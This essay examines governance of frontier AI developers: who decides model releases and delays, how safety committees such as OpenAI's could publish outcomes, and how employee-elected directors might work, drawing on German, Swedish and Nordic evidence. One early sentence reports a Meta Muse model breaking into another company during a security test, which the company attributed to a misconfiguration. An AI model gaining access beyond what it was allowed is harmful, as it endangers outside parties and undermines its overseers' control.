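OpenAI's decision is less clear. Israel National News reported that the company had scrapped the release, while Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) called it a delay. The difference matters because a delayed model should have a test that it can still pass, whereas if OpenAI refused the release, staff need to know whether they may keep using the model. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said that OpenAI wanted models to be safe inside the company as well, but that it had "an extremely high bar" for those it ships to users, which leaves room for a lower standard for internal use.

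### What the cases have in common

Meta also delayed one of its Muse models over safety and security concerns. ETV Bharat reported that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, cited the delay in September 2026 when he suggested that the industry did not need a general slowdown. KTVU reported that a Muse model had broken into another company during a security test that summer, and that Meta blamed a misconfiguration. Zuckerberg is Meta's controlling shareholder, so he can probably delay or release a model even if the other directors disagree.

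In the table, "not established" means that the accounts above do not settle the board's part. Other documents may do so.

| Decision | Attributed to | Board's part | Open questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI launches GPT-4o after about a week of tests (May 2024) | OpenAI | Could overturn the decision; any review not established | Did directors know how short the tests were? |
| Anthropic restricts Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | Anthropic's management | Not established | What had to change before wider release? |
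| Anthropic suspends Claude Fable 5 (2026) | Anthropic | Not established | Who approved its return, and on what evidence? |
| OpenAI pauses some frontier training (August 2026) | OpenAI | Not mentioned in *Path to Astra* | Who decided that training could resume? |
| OpenAI releases GPT-6 Astra with restrictions (September 2026) | OpenAI; executives explained it | SSC could have stopped it; not mentioned in the two safety announcements | Did the SSC vote or set conditions? |
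| Meta delays a Muse model (2026) | Zuckerberg | Not established | What test did the model have to pass? |
| OpenAI holds back GPT-6.1 Astra (September 2026) | OpenAI, after researchers raised concerns | Not established | Is this a delay or a refusal, and may staff use the model? |
| Anthropic delays training and pauses general releases (announced November 2026) | Amodei | Not mentioned by Nolan or Scripps News | What standard must the company meet by January? |

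Most of these decisions are attributed to an executive or only to the company. This is weak evidence that the boards were not involved, because executives normally speak for a company even when its directors have voted. The committee may also influence a release without taking any visible action, if management delays a model because it expects the committee to object.

The list is also a biased sample. Companies have a reason to publicise their own caution, and journalists look for conflict, so neither is likely to report a routine approval, even if the committee asked hard questions. These cases therefore cannot show how often boards step in.

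The best direct evidence about a committee comes from Kolter, the SSC's chair. In November 2025 he declined to say whether it had ever delayed or blocked a release, according to the news agency UNB. The public learned that the committee had requested two delays only when he testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit six months later. He testified before the August pause and both Astra decisions, so his testimony cannot show what the committee did about them.

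### Secrecy and publication

Companies have good reasons to keep a committee's discussions private. Directors may not voice doubts, and engineers may not report problems, if they expect their comments to become public. Publishing a detailed description of a weak safeguard would help attackers until the company fixed it. Competitors could also learn from a release file how close the company is to its next model.

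These arguments for secrecy apply to the discussion and to some of the evidence, but they are much weaker for the outcome. Kolter's testimony about two delay requests gave attackers and competitors almost nothing they could use, so it is hard to see why the number of requests had to be secret in 2025.

Publishing outcomes would also strengthen the committee. If it publicly approves a model's release on three conditions, management cannot quietly drop one. A company that announces only the delays it is proud of gets credit for caution without having to account for what it approved.

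A stronger objection is that publicity could distort the decisions. Directors may avoid a delay if announcing it would hurt the share price, or choose a delay that attracts attention over a less visible release condition that would do more good. Publishing all the committee's decisions every quarter would help with both problems, because a single delay would attract less attention and approvals would get some scrutiny too. A listed company may still have to tell investors about an important delay sooner.

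The US Federal Reserve has long released its records in stages. It announces its interest rate decisions and votes immediately, publishes minutes three weeks later and releases full transcripts after about five years. A safety committee could publish the outcome, the vote count and the conditions within a month, then a summary of the evidence once the company has fixed any weakness that attackers could use. An outside body could hold the complete record from the start and check that the company was not using security as an excuse to withhold embarrassing information. For OpenAI, the California attorney general would be a natural choice, because the office already oversees the 2025 agreements.

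### Signs of a working check

Even this limited information would help outsiders tell a working check from a formality. The number of halts means little without the number of decisions. Suppose a working committee would delay one model in ten on average, and one that is a formality would delay none. If the decisions are independent, the working committee has about a 35% chance of approving ten models in a row (0.9¹⁰). Its chance of approving 30 in a row is only about 4%, so 30 straight approvals would be a reasonable ground for suspicion. Even then, management may have fixed every serious problem before the committee saw it.

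The conditions a committee attaches to a release are often a better sign of good oversight, because a good committee should improve many of the releases it allows. Outsiders can look for differences between what management proposed and what the committee approved, and for later reports on whether the company met the conditions. If a committee never changes anything, either management is exceptionally careful or the committee is not reviewing proposals closely.

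Timing is easier to observe. It is a good sign when a company regularly waits for the committee's vote before announcing a launch date or promising the model to customers.

The most convincing evidence would be a case in which management wanted to release a model, the committee refused, and the model was not released until it passed the committee's test. Neither of the SSC's known requests to delay a release was such a case. These conflicts should be rare at a well-run company. An outsider who hasn't seen one can at least ask whether the chair, rather than an executive, is willing to explain what the committee did.

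Anthropic's January deadline will be an early chance to apply these tests. Before it starts pretraining, the company could publish its own standard, the evidence that it has met that standard, and whether the board's safety and risk committee agrees. If it announces only that it is satisfied, outsiders will have to rely on management's judgment.

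## Ways to put employees on the board

Executives announced nearly all of the release decisions described above. They also appear to be the only employees who vote on frontier developers' boards. Examples include Sam Altman at OpenAI, Dario and Daniela Amodei at Anthropic, and Mark Zuckerberg at Meta. As of December 2026, no frontier developer is known to have a director elected by its workers. OpenAI gave two board seats to chief executives from finance in July, ahead of a possible IPO, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Expands Board With Fintech, Banking Leaders Ahead Of Potential IPO*. In September, it gave another seat to Paul Christiano, a former employee who had left five years earlier.

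### OpenAI's three employee directors

In November 2023, half of OpenAI's six directors worked for the company: Altman, its president Greg Brockman, and its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The three outside directors needed a fourth vote to remove Altman, and Sutskever supplied it. Brockman quit after learning that he was losing his board seat, and within days Sutskever publicly regretted his part in the decision, according to The New Republic's *The (Open)AI Apocalypse is Here*. Altman later returned to the board, as Fan and Nguyen note in a law article on AI companies' governance.

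All three were executive directors, and the staff had elected none of them. Most employees signed a letter demanding that the board, including Sutskever, resign. A worker-elected director who voted as he did would have been opposing most of the electorate. The dispute was about a chief executive, so it is weak evidence of how any of the three would have voted on a model, but it shows that directors who work for the same company and have similar inside knowledge can reach opposite conclusions.

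### Germany, Sweden and the United Kingdom

Germany has the best-known form of codetermination. Workers' representatives sit on the supervisory board, which is separate from the management board that runs the company. The workforce elects a third of the supervisory board in companies with more than 500 employees, and half in companies with more than 2,000. That half includes some union nominees and at least one representative of senior staff.

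Workers have half the seats but less than half the power, because German law usually lets the shareholders' side break ties. The supervisory board needs a two-thirds majority to elect its chair. If no candidate gets one, the shareholders' representatives choose the chair alone, so the chair nearly always comes from their side. A tied motion fails, but the board can vote on it again, and the chair gets an extra vote if the second vote is also tied. On a board of twenty, shareholders' representatives who vote together can therefore win eleven to ten. Large coal and steel companies follow an older rule, under which a neutral member can break the tie.

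Supervisory boards do not normally decide which products a company sells, but German law requires their consent for certain types of transaction. A developer could probably add the release of its most dangerous models to the list of those transactions. If the board refused consent, management could ask the shareholders to override it by a three-quarters majority. A company that gave employees seats on the board, as Germany does, but did not require the board's consent for releases would let its staff help choose who runs the company but give them little say in what it releases.

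Sweden's system would fit more easily into an American company, because its employee directors sit on the same board as the other directors. In companies with at least 25 employees, unions that have a collective agreement can appoint two directors, or three if the company has at least 1,000 employees and operates in several industries. These directors can never outnumber the others, so they lose any vote on which the others agree. They still see the board's papers, take part in the discussion and can put their dissent on record. American AI developers generally have no collective agreement with a union, so they would need another way to choose employee directors.

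Under the UK Corporate Governance Code, which covers companies with a main listing in London, a board can appoint a director from the workforce, set up a formal advisory panel of employees, or make one outside director responsible for listening to staff. It can also combine these methods, or do something else and explain why that works. Few companies have chosen a workforce director, the only one of the three options that gives an employee a vote.

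### Two American bills

In 2018 two US senators introduced bills that would have put worker-elected directors on the boards of large American companies, but neither became law. *Lifting Labor's Voice* (2022), by former Delaware chief justice Leo Strine with Kovvali and Williams, compares the two bills.

Tammy Baldwin's Reward Work Act would have barred a company from the national stock exchanges unless its employees elected at least a third of its directors, with one vote per employee. Elizabeth Warren's Accountable Capitalism Act would have required companies with more than $1 billion in annual receipts to get a federal charter and let employees elect at least 40% of the board. The charter would also have required directors to balance shareholders' financial interests with the interests of others affected by the company, a duty borrowed from Delaware's public benefit corporation.

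The Reward Work Act would now apply to Anthropic but not to OpenAI, which has not listed its shares. Warren's bill would cover both. Either bill would give employees three of the seven seats on Anthropic's board, since a third and two-fifths of seven both round up to three. The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects the other four directors, so the founders and ordinary shareholders would have no directors of their own unless the company enlarged the board.

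Both bills based their thresholds on stock exchange listing or revenue rather than headcount. In *Economic Democracy at Work*, Palladino (2021) warns that a headcount threshold could encourage companies to replace staff with contractors, whereas few companies would choose to earn less to avoid a rule. Her warning applies especially to AI developers, which can become very valuable with a small workforce and are trying to automate their own research.

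Strine and colleagues object that the bills adopt only the board seats from a larger system. In Germany, employees also elect works councils, which negotiate with management about matters such as working hours and performance monitoring. The councils give worker directors information and train many future candidates for the board. Where codetermination is established, the law requires every director, whoever elected them, to serve all the company's stakeholders. A lone employee director in an American company would lack the councils' support and, in an ordinary corporation, would have less freedom to put other interests ahead of the shareholders'.

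The criticism is fair, but an AI developer could easily address part of it by having a standing committee of evaluators and security engineers send the director regular reports. The committee should not deal with pay or working conditions, because American labour law restricts employee committees that management sets up to discuss those subjects.

### Proposals for the age of AI

The Collective Intelligence Project's *Shared Code* suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic could give worker-run committees more say over decisions that management usually makes, and praises German codetermination. It says the staff with a voice should range from elite engineers to support workers. It also proposes that a council of experts and members of the public could hold a board seat.

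Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company, went public in 2021 with a special class of employee stock carrying ten times the normal votes. Anthropic's Class E shares carry much narrower rights, since they don't let staff elect directors. Attaching votes to shares also favours the largest shareholders, who in a young company are usually the founders. A staff ballot that gives each employee one vote avoids this.

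The International High-Level Expert Committee on Democracy at Work's *Towards a Right to Shape AI* goes further, proposing that workers hold a third of board seats in companies with 50 to 1,000 employees and half in larger ones. Their representatives would have the same duties as other directors and access to board committees. The paper builds on a February 2026 report for the Spanish government and is hosted by the University of Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI. It cites Sweden as the model for the one-third share and Germany for the half, but Swedish law gives workers two or three seats whatever the size of the board, and in most large German companies the chair has a casting vote. The proposed half share is closer to Germany's rule for coal and steel companies.

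This proposal is for companies in general, and most of it concerns AI's effects on workers rather than whether a model is safe to sell. But it would also let works councils veto AI systems that change how people work. An unreleased model that an AI developer's engineers use to write code changes how they work, so the proposal, read literally, would let staff block much internal deployment, the stage that developers' own rules cover least well. The veto would not replace a safety review, because employees might well use it to protect their jobs rather than to contain a dangerous model.

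In October 2026 Representative Pramila Jayapal released a framework for a National AI Charter Act. Under it, each AI company's board would include a technical safety specialist, a union representative and a public-interest advocate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). The union representative and the safety specialist might come from outside the company. The framework has not yet been introduced as a bill and does not define an AI company.

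An Oxford institute and a Harvard labour centre organised an invitation-only conference on worker voice inside frontier developers, scheduled for November 20 in London. The announcement, Democratic Intelligence's *AI* (2026), lists lab staff among the expected participants and a public pledge as the closing item.

### Creating a seat without a new law

A Delaware company can put an employee on its board without new federal legislation. Shareholders elect the directors, so a staff ballot has no legal effect by itself. However, the company's charter can give a class of employee-held shares the right to elect one director, or whoever controls the board can promise to elect the winner of a staff ballot. The charter right is stronger because a controlling shareholder can abandon a promise more easily.

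At Anthropic, the Trust could offer one of its four seats to the winner of a staff election. The Trust would then freely choose only three of the seven directors and lose its majority. Adding two seats to the board, one for the staff and one for the Trust, would preserve the Trust's control by giving it five of nine seats.

OpenAI would have to decide which board the employee should join. The OpenAI Foundation appoints the operating company's directors and could choose an employee as one of them. But the Safety and Security Committee (SSC), which can stop launches, belongs to the foundation's own board. An employee who joined only the operating company's board would hear about launches but have no vote on the SSC.

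### Who votes and who may stand

The purpose of the seat should determine who votes to fill it. *Codetermination's Moment of Truth* (Dammann, 2024) observes that supporters of codetermination have different aims, from better pay to limiting the political power of big companies. If the aim is to improve release decisions, the voters should be good at recognising someone who understands the evidence and will speak up.

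The winner of an all-staff ballot has a mandate that management cannot dismiss as the view of one worried team. But safety researchers will usually be a small minority of voters. If 200 of a company's 4,000 employees work on safety, they have 5% of the votes, and a popular product manager could easily beat their candidate. A company could instead let only safety staff vote, but management decides who works on those teams, so it can reshape or abolish the electorate by reorganising them. OpenAI disbanded its superalignment team, which worked on controlling future AI systems, in May 2024.

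A good compromise would be to have safety and security staff nominate several candidates and let all employees choose among them. An outside body should run the vote by secret ballot, since votes could otherwise reveal who distrusts management. Executives and their direct reports should not be eligible. Candidates should also have worked at the company for a year or two, so that they know where to look for problems and are familiar to voters.

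The company also has to decide whether staff abroad can vote. Dammann points out that including them improves the flow of information to the board but raises some of the costs of codetermination. Strine and colleagues would restrict the vote to workers in the United States. That restriction makes little sense for release decisions, because an evaluator in London may know as much about a model as one in San Francisco. Contractors who write test questions or label dangerous outputs may see failures that nobody else does, but they are harder to include because many work for other firms and leave after a few weeks. The company could at least give them a way to send evidence to the employee director.

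### Terms and protection from dismissal

German works council members serve four years, which, according to Strine and colleagues, gives them time to develop expertise and a record that voters can judge. Many staff at an AI company may leave sooner than that, so a single three-year term would probably be better. The director would have time to learn the job and would not have to campaign for re-election, though voters could not reward or punish their performance.

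Whether an employee director's seat works probably depends most on protection from dismissal. Most American employees can be fired at any time without a reason. If the seat ends with the job, the chief executive can remove a director who causes trouble by firing them. The director should therefore keep the seat until the end of the term, even after leaving the company.

Losing a salary would still be a serious threat. German law forbids employers to retaliate against works council members, and an employer that wants to fire one for misconduct needs the council's consent or a court order. An American company could put similar protection in the employment contract. An outside arbitrator would decide whether there was good cause to fire the director, and the protection would last for two years after the director's term, since the director may then be working for managers whose plans they opposed.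 A formula should set the director's pay and share awards throughout the protected period.

The arbitrator should be independent so that the company doesn't judge its own allegations against an employee director. An employee director would handle sensitive information every week, so a company that wanted to fire one could easily allege mishandling. OpenAI made that allegation, rightly or wrongly, when it dismissed three safety researchers in October. The researchers say the company punished them for being outspoken about safety (Huo, 2026, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*).

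### Committee access, secrecy and recusal

A board can sideline an employee director by moving the real decision to a committee. Dammann notes that a codetermination law would therefore need rules on committee membership. Swedish law lets an employee representative join the discussions when a few directors or officials prepare a matter for the board. An AI developer should at least let the employee director attend safety committee meetings, read the full release file and question the testers.

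It is less clear whether the employee director should also vote on the safety committee. The committee is better protected from management if its members may not work for the developer, and an employee with a vote would be an exception to that rule. But one employee cannot outvote four independent members on a committee of five. A vote seems reasonable if the employee has strong protection from dismissal. Without that protection, attending without a vote is safer, because a vote that management can influence may be worse than no vote.

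Directors have to keep board business confidential, which makes it hard for employees to hold the director they elected to account. They may ask why their representative approved a model when the reason is a test result the director cannot reveal. At a listed company such as Anthropic, news of an unannounced delay could also move the share price, so a leak could lead to insider trading. The board should agree in advance on what the director can tell staff, such as the number of release decisions and, after each launch, whether the director dissented.

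An engineer may ask an employee director to keep a warning secret, but a director who learns of a serious danger has to tell the board. The director can therefore promise only to protect the engineer's name where possible.

An employee director will sometimes need to withdraw from a vote. Swedish employee directors may not take part in decisions on collective agreements or strikes. At an AI developer, the obvious cases are pay negotiations and the director's own employment. A less obvious case is a release decision where the director ran the tests the board is discussing. The director should answer questions about the tests but not vote if their quality is in dispute. Owning company shares should not disqualify the employee director unless it also disqualifies the chief executive, who usually owns many more.

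### Why the director is not a delegate

Delaware law does not allow a director elected by staff to vote simply as the staff wish. In *Phillips v. Insituform* (1987), the Court of Chancery said that directors elected by a particular class of shareholders owe loyalty to the company and all its shareholders, with no special duty to the class that elected them. The same principle would apply to a director whom employees elected through their shares.

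Suppose 70% of staff say in a survey that a model is not ready, but the director learns from the file that engineers fixed the main weakness a week ago, which most staff do not know. The survey is still useful, because a well-informed workforce may have noticed something the file omits, and the director can ask what it was. But the director has to decide on the full evidence. A candidate can therefore promise to examine internal deployment closely, but cannot properly promise to vote against every new model.

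The goals a director may put ahead of profit depend on the company's legal form. An employee director would have the clearest legal basis for opposing a profitable release at OpenAI, where directors must consider only the mission on safety questions, and the weakest at an ordinary corporation such as Meta.

### The case for and against employee directors

The best argument for an employee director is that they may learn of releases early. Helen Toner testified that before she saw posts about ChatGPT online, an OpenAI employee asked another director whether the board knew about it, according to tportal's *Altman?*, a Croatian report on the trial. An employee also told a director about the test of GPT-4 in India. In both cases, staff knew before the board did. Palladino argues more generally that workers acquire practical knowledge together, and that much of it never reaches the people who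 govern the company.

Employees can inform directors without having a vote on the board. In the ChatGPT case, an employee did so just by asking a question, and a company could arrange such conversations regularly. The elected employee may also know little about a particular model. Still, a director can demand documents and keep asking until someone answers, whereas an employee who raises a concern has to hope that a director follows it up. It also helps that the other directors hear the answer at the same time.

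Employees are also hard to replace. Few people can evaluate or secure a frontier model, and a developer that loses several of them at once may have to slow down. This gives management a reason to take the employee director seriously. But the bargaining power belongs to the workforce, so the director can use it only when colleagues agree. In 2023, OpenAI's staff used theirs to bring back the chief executive whom the board had removed. This power may also shrink as companies automate more of their research.

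The most serious objection is that staff own shares. *Time* lists OpenAI's employees, "who held valuable equity in the company", among those who pressed for Altman's return. *Shared Code* concedes that employees with large financial rewards at stake may not act in the public interest. An engineer who owns $5 million of stock loses $200,000 if a delay lowers the price by 4%.

Wealth does not determine how people vote, though. Mission Local reported that five Anthropic employees together gave $2.2 million to Public First, a political group that mainly backed an advocate of state safety rules for frontier developers. They gave more than Dario Amodei did. One of them was Jan Leike, who had left OpenAI over safety. This is weak evidence about employees in general, since people who donate to such causes are unusual, and supporting a law that binds every developer is easier than delaying your own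 company's product. A more reliable remedy is to have the director sell most of their shares, or exchange them for a diversified fund, before joining the board. This is simpler at Anthropic, whose shares trade publicly, than at OpenAI.

Employees depend on management for promotions, research budgets and access to computing power as well as their jobs, and a contract cannot easily protect all of these. Outside directors may also want to please the chief executive, but few of them rely on the company for their careers. A recent former employee would face less pressure to please management.

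Staff may also want to release what they have built. People who have spent a year on a model tend to believe in it, and delays disappoint their customers and colleagues. But OpenAI's own researchers raised the concerns that led it to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra. The same company can have both eager and cautious staff, which is another reason to let safety and security staff nominate the candidates.

One well-protected employee director seems worthwhile just for the information they would bring to the board. A large bloc is harder to justify because employees share the same financial interest in the company, which would influence every vote they cast.

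### What a minority can do on a board of nine

To estimate how much employee directors could change the outcome, suppose a board has nine members, all of them vote, and a release needs five votes. Some directors are committed opponents who always vote against release. Each of the others votes for it with probability 0.8, independently of the rest.

With *k* committed opponents, *n* = 9 − *k* directors remain. The release fails if four or fewer of them support it. For up to four opponents, the probability of failure is

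Σ C(*n*, *i*) × 0.8ⁱ × 0.2ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from *i* = 0 to 4,

where C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* supporters from *n* directors. With three opponents, six directors remain and at least five must agree. The chance that all six do is 0.8⁶, or 26.2%, and the chance that exactly five do is 6 × 0.8⁵ × 0.2, or 39.3%. The release therefore passes 65.5% of the time and fails 34.5% of the time.

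| Committed opponents | Chance that the release fails | Rule that would give employees this many of nine seats |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0% | No employee directors |
| 1 | 5.6% | A single workforce director, as the UK Code allows |
| 2 | 14.8% | Sweden's rule for most companies |
| 3 | 34.5% | Germany's one-third rule; Reward Work Act |
| 4 | 67.2% | Accountable Capitalism Act |

One committed opponent barely changes the chance that a release fails to win approval, but adding a fourth nearly doubles it, because every remaining director must then vote in favour. The table shows an extreme case. Real employee directors would often favour release, and one who had decided to oppose every model before reading the file would probably breach their duties. Committed opponents also block safe models as readily as dangerous ones.

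The least realistic assumption is that directors vote independently. They read the same file, hear the same presentation from management and listen to one another, so they tend to be right or wrong together. In the extreme case, all the directors who are not committed opponents vote the same way, with an 80% chance of favouring release. The release then fails 20% of the time whether there are no opponents or four, so the opponents have no power. A minority has the most power when the other directors are already divided.

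Discussion can also help the minority. Suppose a single employee director opposes a release and shows the board a flaw in the tests, which lowers each of the other eight directors' chance of voting for it from 80% to 50%. If those eight still vote independently, the release fails 63.7% of the time, nearly as often as with four committed opponents who persuade nobody.

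## What research finds about employee directors

No frontier AI developer is known to have a worker-elected director, so the evidence on what such directors do comes from ordinary European companies. Economists have mostly studied whether employee directors raise wages or discourage investment. AI developers depend heavily on investment because they need enormous sums for computing. The main studies hardly address whether employee directors make a company safer.

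Simply comparing companies with and without worker directors is misleading because the two groups differ in other ways. For example, large companies are more likely to have worker directors and tend to pay more. The best studies therefore use a legal rule that gave worker directors to some companies but not to otherwise very similar ones.

### Germany's 1994 reform

Until 1994, workers elected a third of the supervisory board at nearly every German stock corporation, however small. A reform then ended this requirement for corporations with 500 or fewer employees founded on or after August 10, 1994. Older corporations had to keep their worker directors and could not avoid the requirement by reincorporating.

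*Labor in the Boardroom* (Jäger, Schoefer and Heining, 2020) compared corporations founded in the two years before the cutoff with those founded in the two years after it. A last-minute political compromise set the date, so founders had little opportunity to wait for it, and the researchers found no jump in new corporations afterwards. They also tracked limited liability companies founded in the same periods. The reform did not change the rules for those companies, so comparing the older ones with the newer ones shows whether a slight difference in age matters by itself.

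The reform changed who sat on boards. Among listed corporations with fewer than 500 employees, workers held 29.9% of board seats in those founded before 1994 and 3.0% in those founded later.

Having worker directors made little difference to wages. After adjusting for the kinds of workers each company employed, the researchers estimated that worker directors raised pay by 0.4% to 2.3%. None of these estimates was clearly different from zero, and the most precise comparisons ruled out an effect above about 4%. Estimates of how much American unions raise pay are typically 10% to 20%.

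A more surprising result is that corporations with worker directors had more fixed assets per worker, such as buildings, equipment and patents. The best estimates of the difference are over 50%, though with a wide margin of error, and the difference in total fixed assets was not statistically significant. Economists who oppose worker directors often argue that such directors reduce investment through a problem called hold-up. Once a company has paid for a factory, workers with power on the board can demand a larger share of what it earns, so investors who expect this will put in less money to begin with. The results are better evidence that worker directors did not drive investment away than that they attracted it.

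The evidence that worker directors reduce outsourcing is weaker. In an earlier version of the paper, Jäger, Schoefer and Heining (2019) reported that corporations with worker directors outsourced less. The share of the value of their sales that they produced themselves was higher by about 16 percentage points, compared with an average of 43% in the comparison group. In the 2020 version, which used a smaller sample of companies, this effect shrank towards zero.

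These were mostly small companies. Fewer than 7% of the stock corporations founded after the reform reached 500 employees, and most of those in the study were not listed on a stock exchange. The researchers had no data on dividends or share values, so they could not tell whether shareholders paid for the additional investment.

### Finland and Norway

In 1991 Finland gave workers in companies with at least 150 employees a right to be represented in company decisions. Each company negotiates the form of representation with its staff. If they can't agree, workers may choose a fifth of the members of either a board or the management group, and the company decides which. *Voice at Work* (Harju, Jäger and Schoefer, 2024) compared companies at or just above the 150-employee threshold with somewhat smaller ones, before and after the law took effect.

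Output per worker rose by about 7% relative to the smaller companies. Workers were also about 14% less likely to lose their jobs and end up out of work, although this may be specific to Finland's deep recession at the time. The number who left voluntarily for another job did not clearly change.

Finnish representatives achieved this with very little formal power. Early on, most of them sat on management teams, where almost none could vote. Harju and colleagues later surveyed 111 representatives, and fewer than 5% thought they could influence strategic decisions about production, outsourcing or investment. Only a fifth of those invited replied, but interviews also suggested that the representatives' role was mainly to pass on information. Better information alone seems to have had some value, which is encouraging for a company that wants an employee to attend its safety committee without a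 vote. But these findings give little reason to think that such an employee could stop a launch.

Norway is a closer match for American companies because its worker directors usually sit on a single board with the other directors. Blandhol, Mogstad and colleagues (2020), in *Do Employees Benefit from Worker Representation on Corporate Boards?*, used records on about 1.5 million workers and 128,000 companies from 2004 to 2014. Workers who moved to a company with worker directors gained about 4% in pay, compared with former colleagues who moved between companies without them. Pay was also steadier at companies with worker directors. When a company's value added (its revenue minus the cost of its inputs) fell by 10%, wages fell by 0.2% at these companies, compared with 0.9% at the others.

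These benefits seem to come from the companies' size and unionisation rather than from the directors. Companies with worker directors were larger and more unionised, both of which go with higher and steadier pay, and the advantage disappeared once the researchers accounted for these differences. Norwegian workers gain the right to board seats when their company reaches a certain size. Many more companies had worker directors just above that size than just below it, yet pay was no higher. Pay also did not change significantly in the years after a company got its first worker director.

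The same mistake would be easy to make with AI developers. A company that volunteers to give an employee a board seat is probably already more willing than its rivals to hear bad news, so a good safety record afterward would not show that the director caused it.

### Why some studies find losses

In the early 2000s, Gary Gorton and Frank Schmid reached a more negative conclusion about Germany. They studied large listed companies, where workers hold a third of the supervisory board seats, or half if the company has more than 2,000 employees. They estimated that companies where workers held half the seats traded at a discount of about 31% to those where workers held a third.

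| Study | Companies or workers compared | Worker representation compared | Main outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jäger and colleagues, Germany | Stock corporations founded just before and just after August 1994 | A third of seats against none | Wages, capital, output |
| Harju and colleagues, Finland | Companies above and below 150 employees, before and after 1991 | A negotiated voice, often without a vote, against none | Productivity, pay, job losses |
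| Blandhol and colleagues, Norway | People changing jobs; companies near a size cutoff; earlier and later adopters | A minority of seats against none | Pay, steadiness of pay, company performance |
| Gorton and Schmid, Germany | Large listed companies above and below 2,000 employees | Half of seats against a third | Share value |

The German results could both be right, because the studies looked at different changes and measured different outcomes. Going from no worker directors to a third of the board leaves shareholders with a comfortable majority, but workers with half the seats can defeat a proposal unless the shareholders' side stays united. As for outcomes, if worker directors persuade a company to build a factory instead of paying dividends, its capital grows while its shares may become less attractive to investors.

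The 1994 comparison is a more reliable test of cause and effect because it relies on a company's founding date, which never changes. A company with more than 2,000 employees differs from a smaller one in many ways besides its board, and it can drop below the threshold when business is bad. But only Gorton and Schmid looked at share value, so the 1994 comparison does not refute their main finding.

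A board that sometimes turns down profitable but dangerous releases will probably cost shareholders money, at least in the short term, so a lower share price would not necessarily mean the board had failed as a safety check. Investors would want to know how much lower the price is, and the public would also want to know how much safety improves.

Jäger, Noy and Schoefer (2022) reviewed the evidence in *Codetermination and Power in the Workplace* and concluded that board seats for workers have mostly had no effect or slightly positive ones. Worker directors are usually a minority and often defer to the shareholders' side because staff also benefit when the company does well. The researchers found little good causal evidence on stronger arrangements, such as equal board representation in the German coal and steel industries.

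Jäger and Schoefer (2026), in *Worker Voice and Firm Governance*, suggest two other reasons for the small effects. Many European employers already consult their staff informally, and unions and labour laws may already deal with the problems that worker directors could solve. These explanations would make European results a poor guide to American companies, which have weaker unions. However, Jäger and Schoefer cite a 2025 study of large French companies that found similar results, even though French labour relations are much more hostile than German or Finnish ones.

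Jäger and Schoefer worked on the 1994 study, the Finnish study and both overviews, so the agreement among these is weaker evidence than it would be if separate teams had written them. Other researchers wrote the Norwegian and French studies, which makes the overall finding of small effects more convincing.

### Evidence closer to safety

The Finnish study is a limited test of whether employee representation improves workplace safety. Harju and colleagues found no effect on how often workers were off sick, and the estimate was precise. But nearly all Finnish workplaces of that size already had a health and safety representative, at least by 2009, so representation in management may have added little. Sick leave is also a poor measure of whether a company's products are safe for people who don't work there.

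The 1994 study provides some indirect evidence on risk-taking. If worker directors made companies much more cautious, fewer of those companies should fail. Jäger and colleagues found no clear difference in how many corporations closed or went bankrupt over 20 years. In the 2019 version, corporations with worker directors paid slightly less interest on their debt, which could mean they chose safer projects, but the difference was not statistically significant. Neither result rules out more caution about rare disasters, because most bankruptcies have ordinary causes.

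Worker directors seem to protect jobs. Besides the Finnish result, Harju and colleagues cite studies that linked board representation to fewer dismissals in Denmark, Norway, Sweden and Germany. This suggests that worker directors pay most attention to dangers to the workers who elect them. They might pay much less attention to a flaw that could harm the public without putting jobs at risk.

### Volkswagen's emissions fraud

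Board seats can achieve little when the people who know about a problem hide it, as happened at Volkswagen. In September 2015, American regulators revealed that the company had installed software in its diesel cars that detected official emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. Volkswagen said the software was in about 11 million cars worldwide.

Employee representatives held half the seats on Volkswagen's supervisory board throughout the fraud. The state of Lower Saxony, a large shareholder with two seats and a strong interest in local jobs, sometimes sided with them, so they had one of the best chances of winning a vote of any worker directors.

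There is no known vote on the software. When Volkswagen pleaded guilty in the United States in 2017, it accepted a statement of facts about how the fraud began. According to that statement, some engineers objected to the software in 2006, but a manager told them to go ahead and not to get caught. Their objections stayed within the part of the company responsible for the problem.

Volkswagen's employee representatives are known to have been told very little. Olaf Lies, a Lower Saxony minister on the supervisory board, told the BBC that the board had learned of the problem only shortly before the media did. Lies sat on the shareholders' side, but he was describing the whole board. Bernd Osterloh, who led the works council and sat on the board, wrote to staff that Volkswagen needed a culture in which people could report problems and argue with their superiors. Both men had reasons to distance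 themselves from the scandal, and their statements do not prove that no employee representative had heard rumours.

This weakens the argument that staff will tell an employee director what management has kept from the board. At OpenAI, an employee told a director about the test in India, but nothing suggests that doing so meant admitting to a crime. At Volkswagen, the engineers who knew about the software risked incriminating themselves by speaking up. An employee director is therefore more likely to hear about things staff can safely mention than about deliberate misconduct by a small team.

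The Volkswagen scandal alone cannot show whether worker directors generally reduce misconduct. Boeing had no worker-elected directors, and its board also failed to learn about serious safety problems in time. Volkswagen's case does show that a company should not treat an employee's board seat as a reporting system. In 2006, the engineers needed someone they could safely tell, and that person needed a way to reach the board without going through their manager.

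### What a works council can control

Employees at Deutsche Telekom, the German telecommunications company, have unusual influence over AI through a works council rather than through seats on the supervisory board. *Human-centered AI through employee participation* (Haipeter, Wannöffel and colleagues, 2024) describes a series of agreements that the company's group works council has negotiated with management since 2016. The two sides adopted an "AI Manifesto" with principles for new systems and a process for deciding whether to introduce them. The agreements allow the works council to veto a system.

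The works council had legal rights that did not depend on management's goodwill. Under German law, an employer needs a works council's consent before introducing technology that could monitor employees' behaviour or performance, which covers a great deal of workplace software. Since 2021, a works council that has to assess an AI system can also bring in an outside expert without management's permission. OpenAI's safety committee is not publicly known to have this right.

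However, the veto covers AI that Deutsche Telekom uses on or alongside its own staff, not the release of AI products to customers. Under a similar agreement, an AI developer's employees might be able to stop management from using a model to rate their work, but they could not stop the company from selling the same model to the public.

There could be some overlap during internal deployment, because an agent that writes code on the company's computers might also record what each engineer does. The works council could then ask who sees the records and what the agent may access, but these questions would not replace a safety review.

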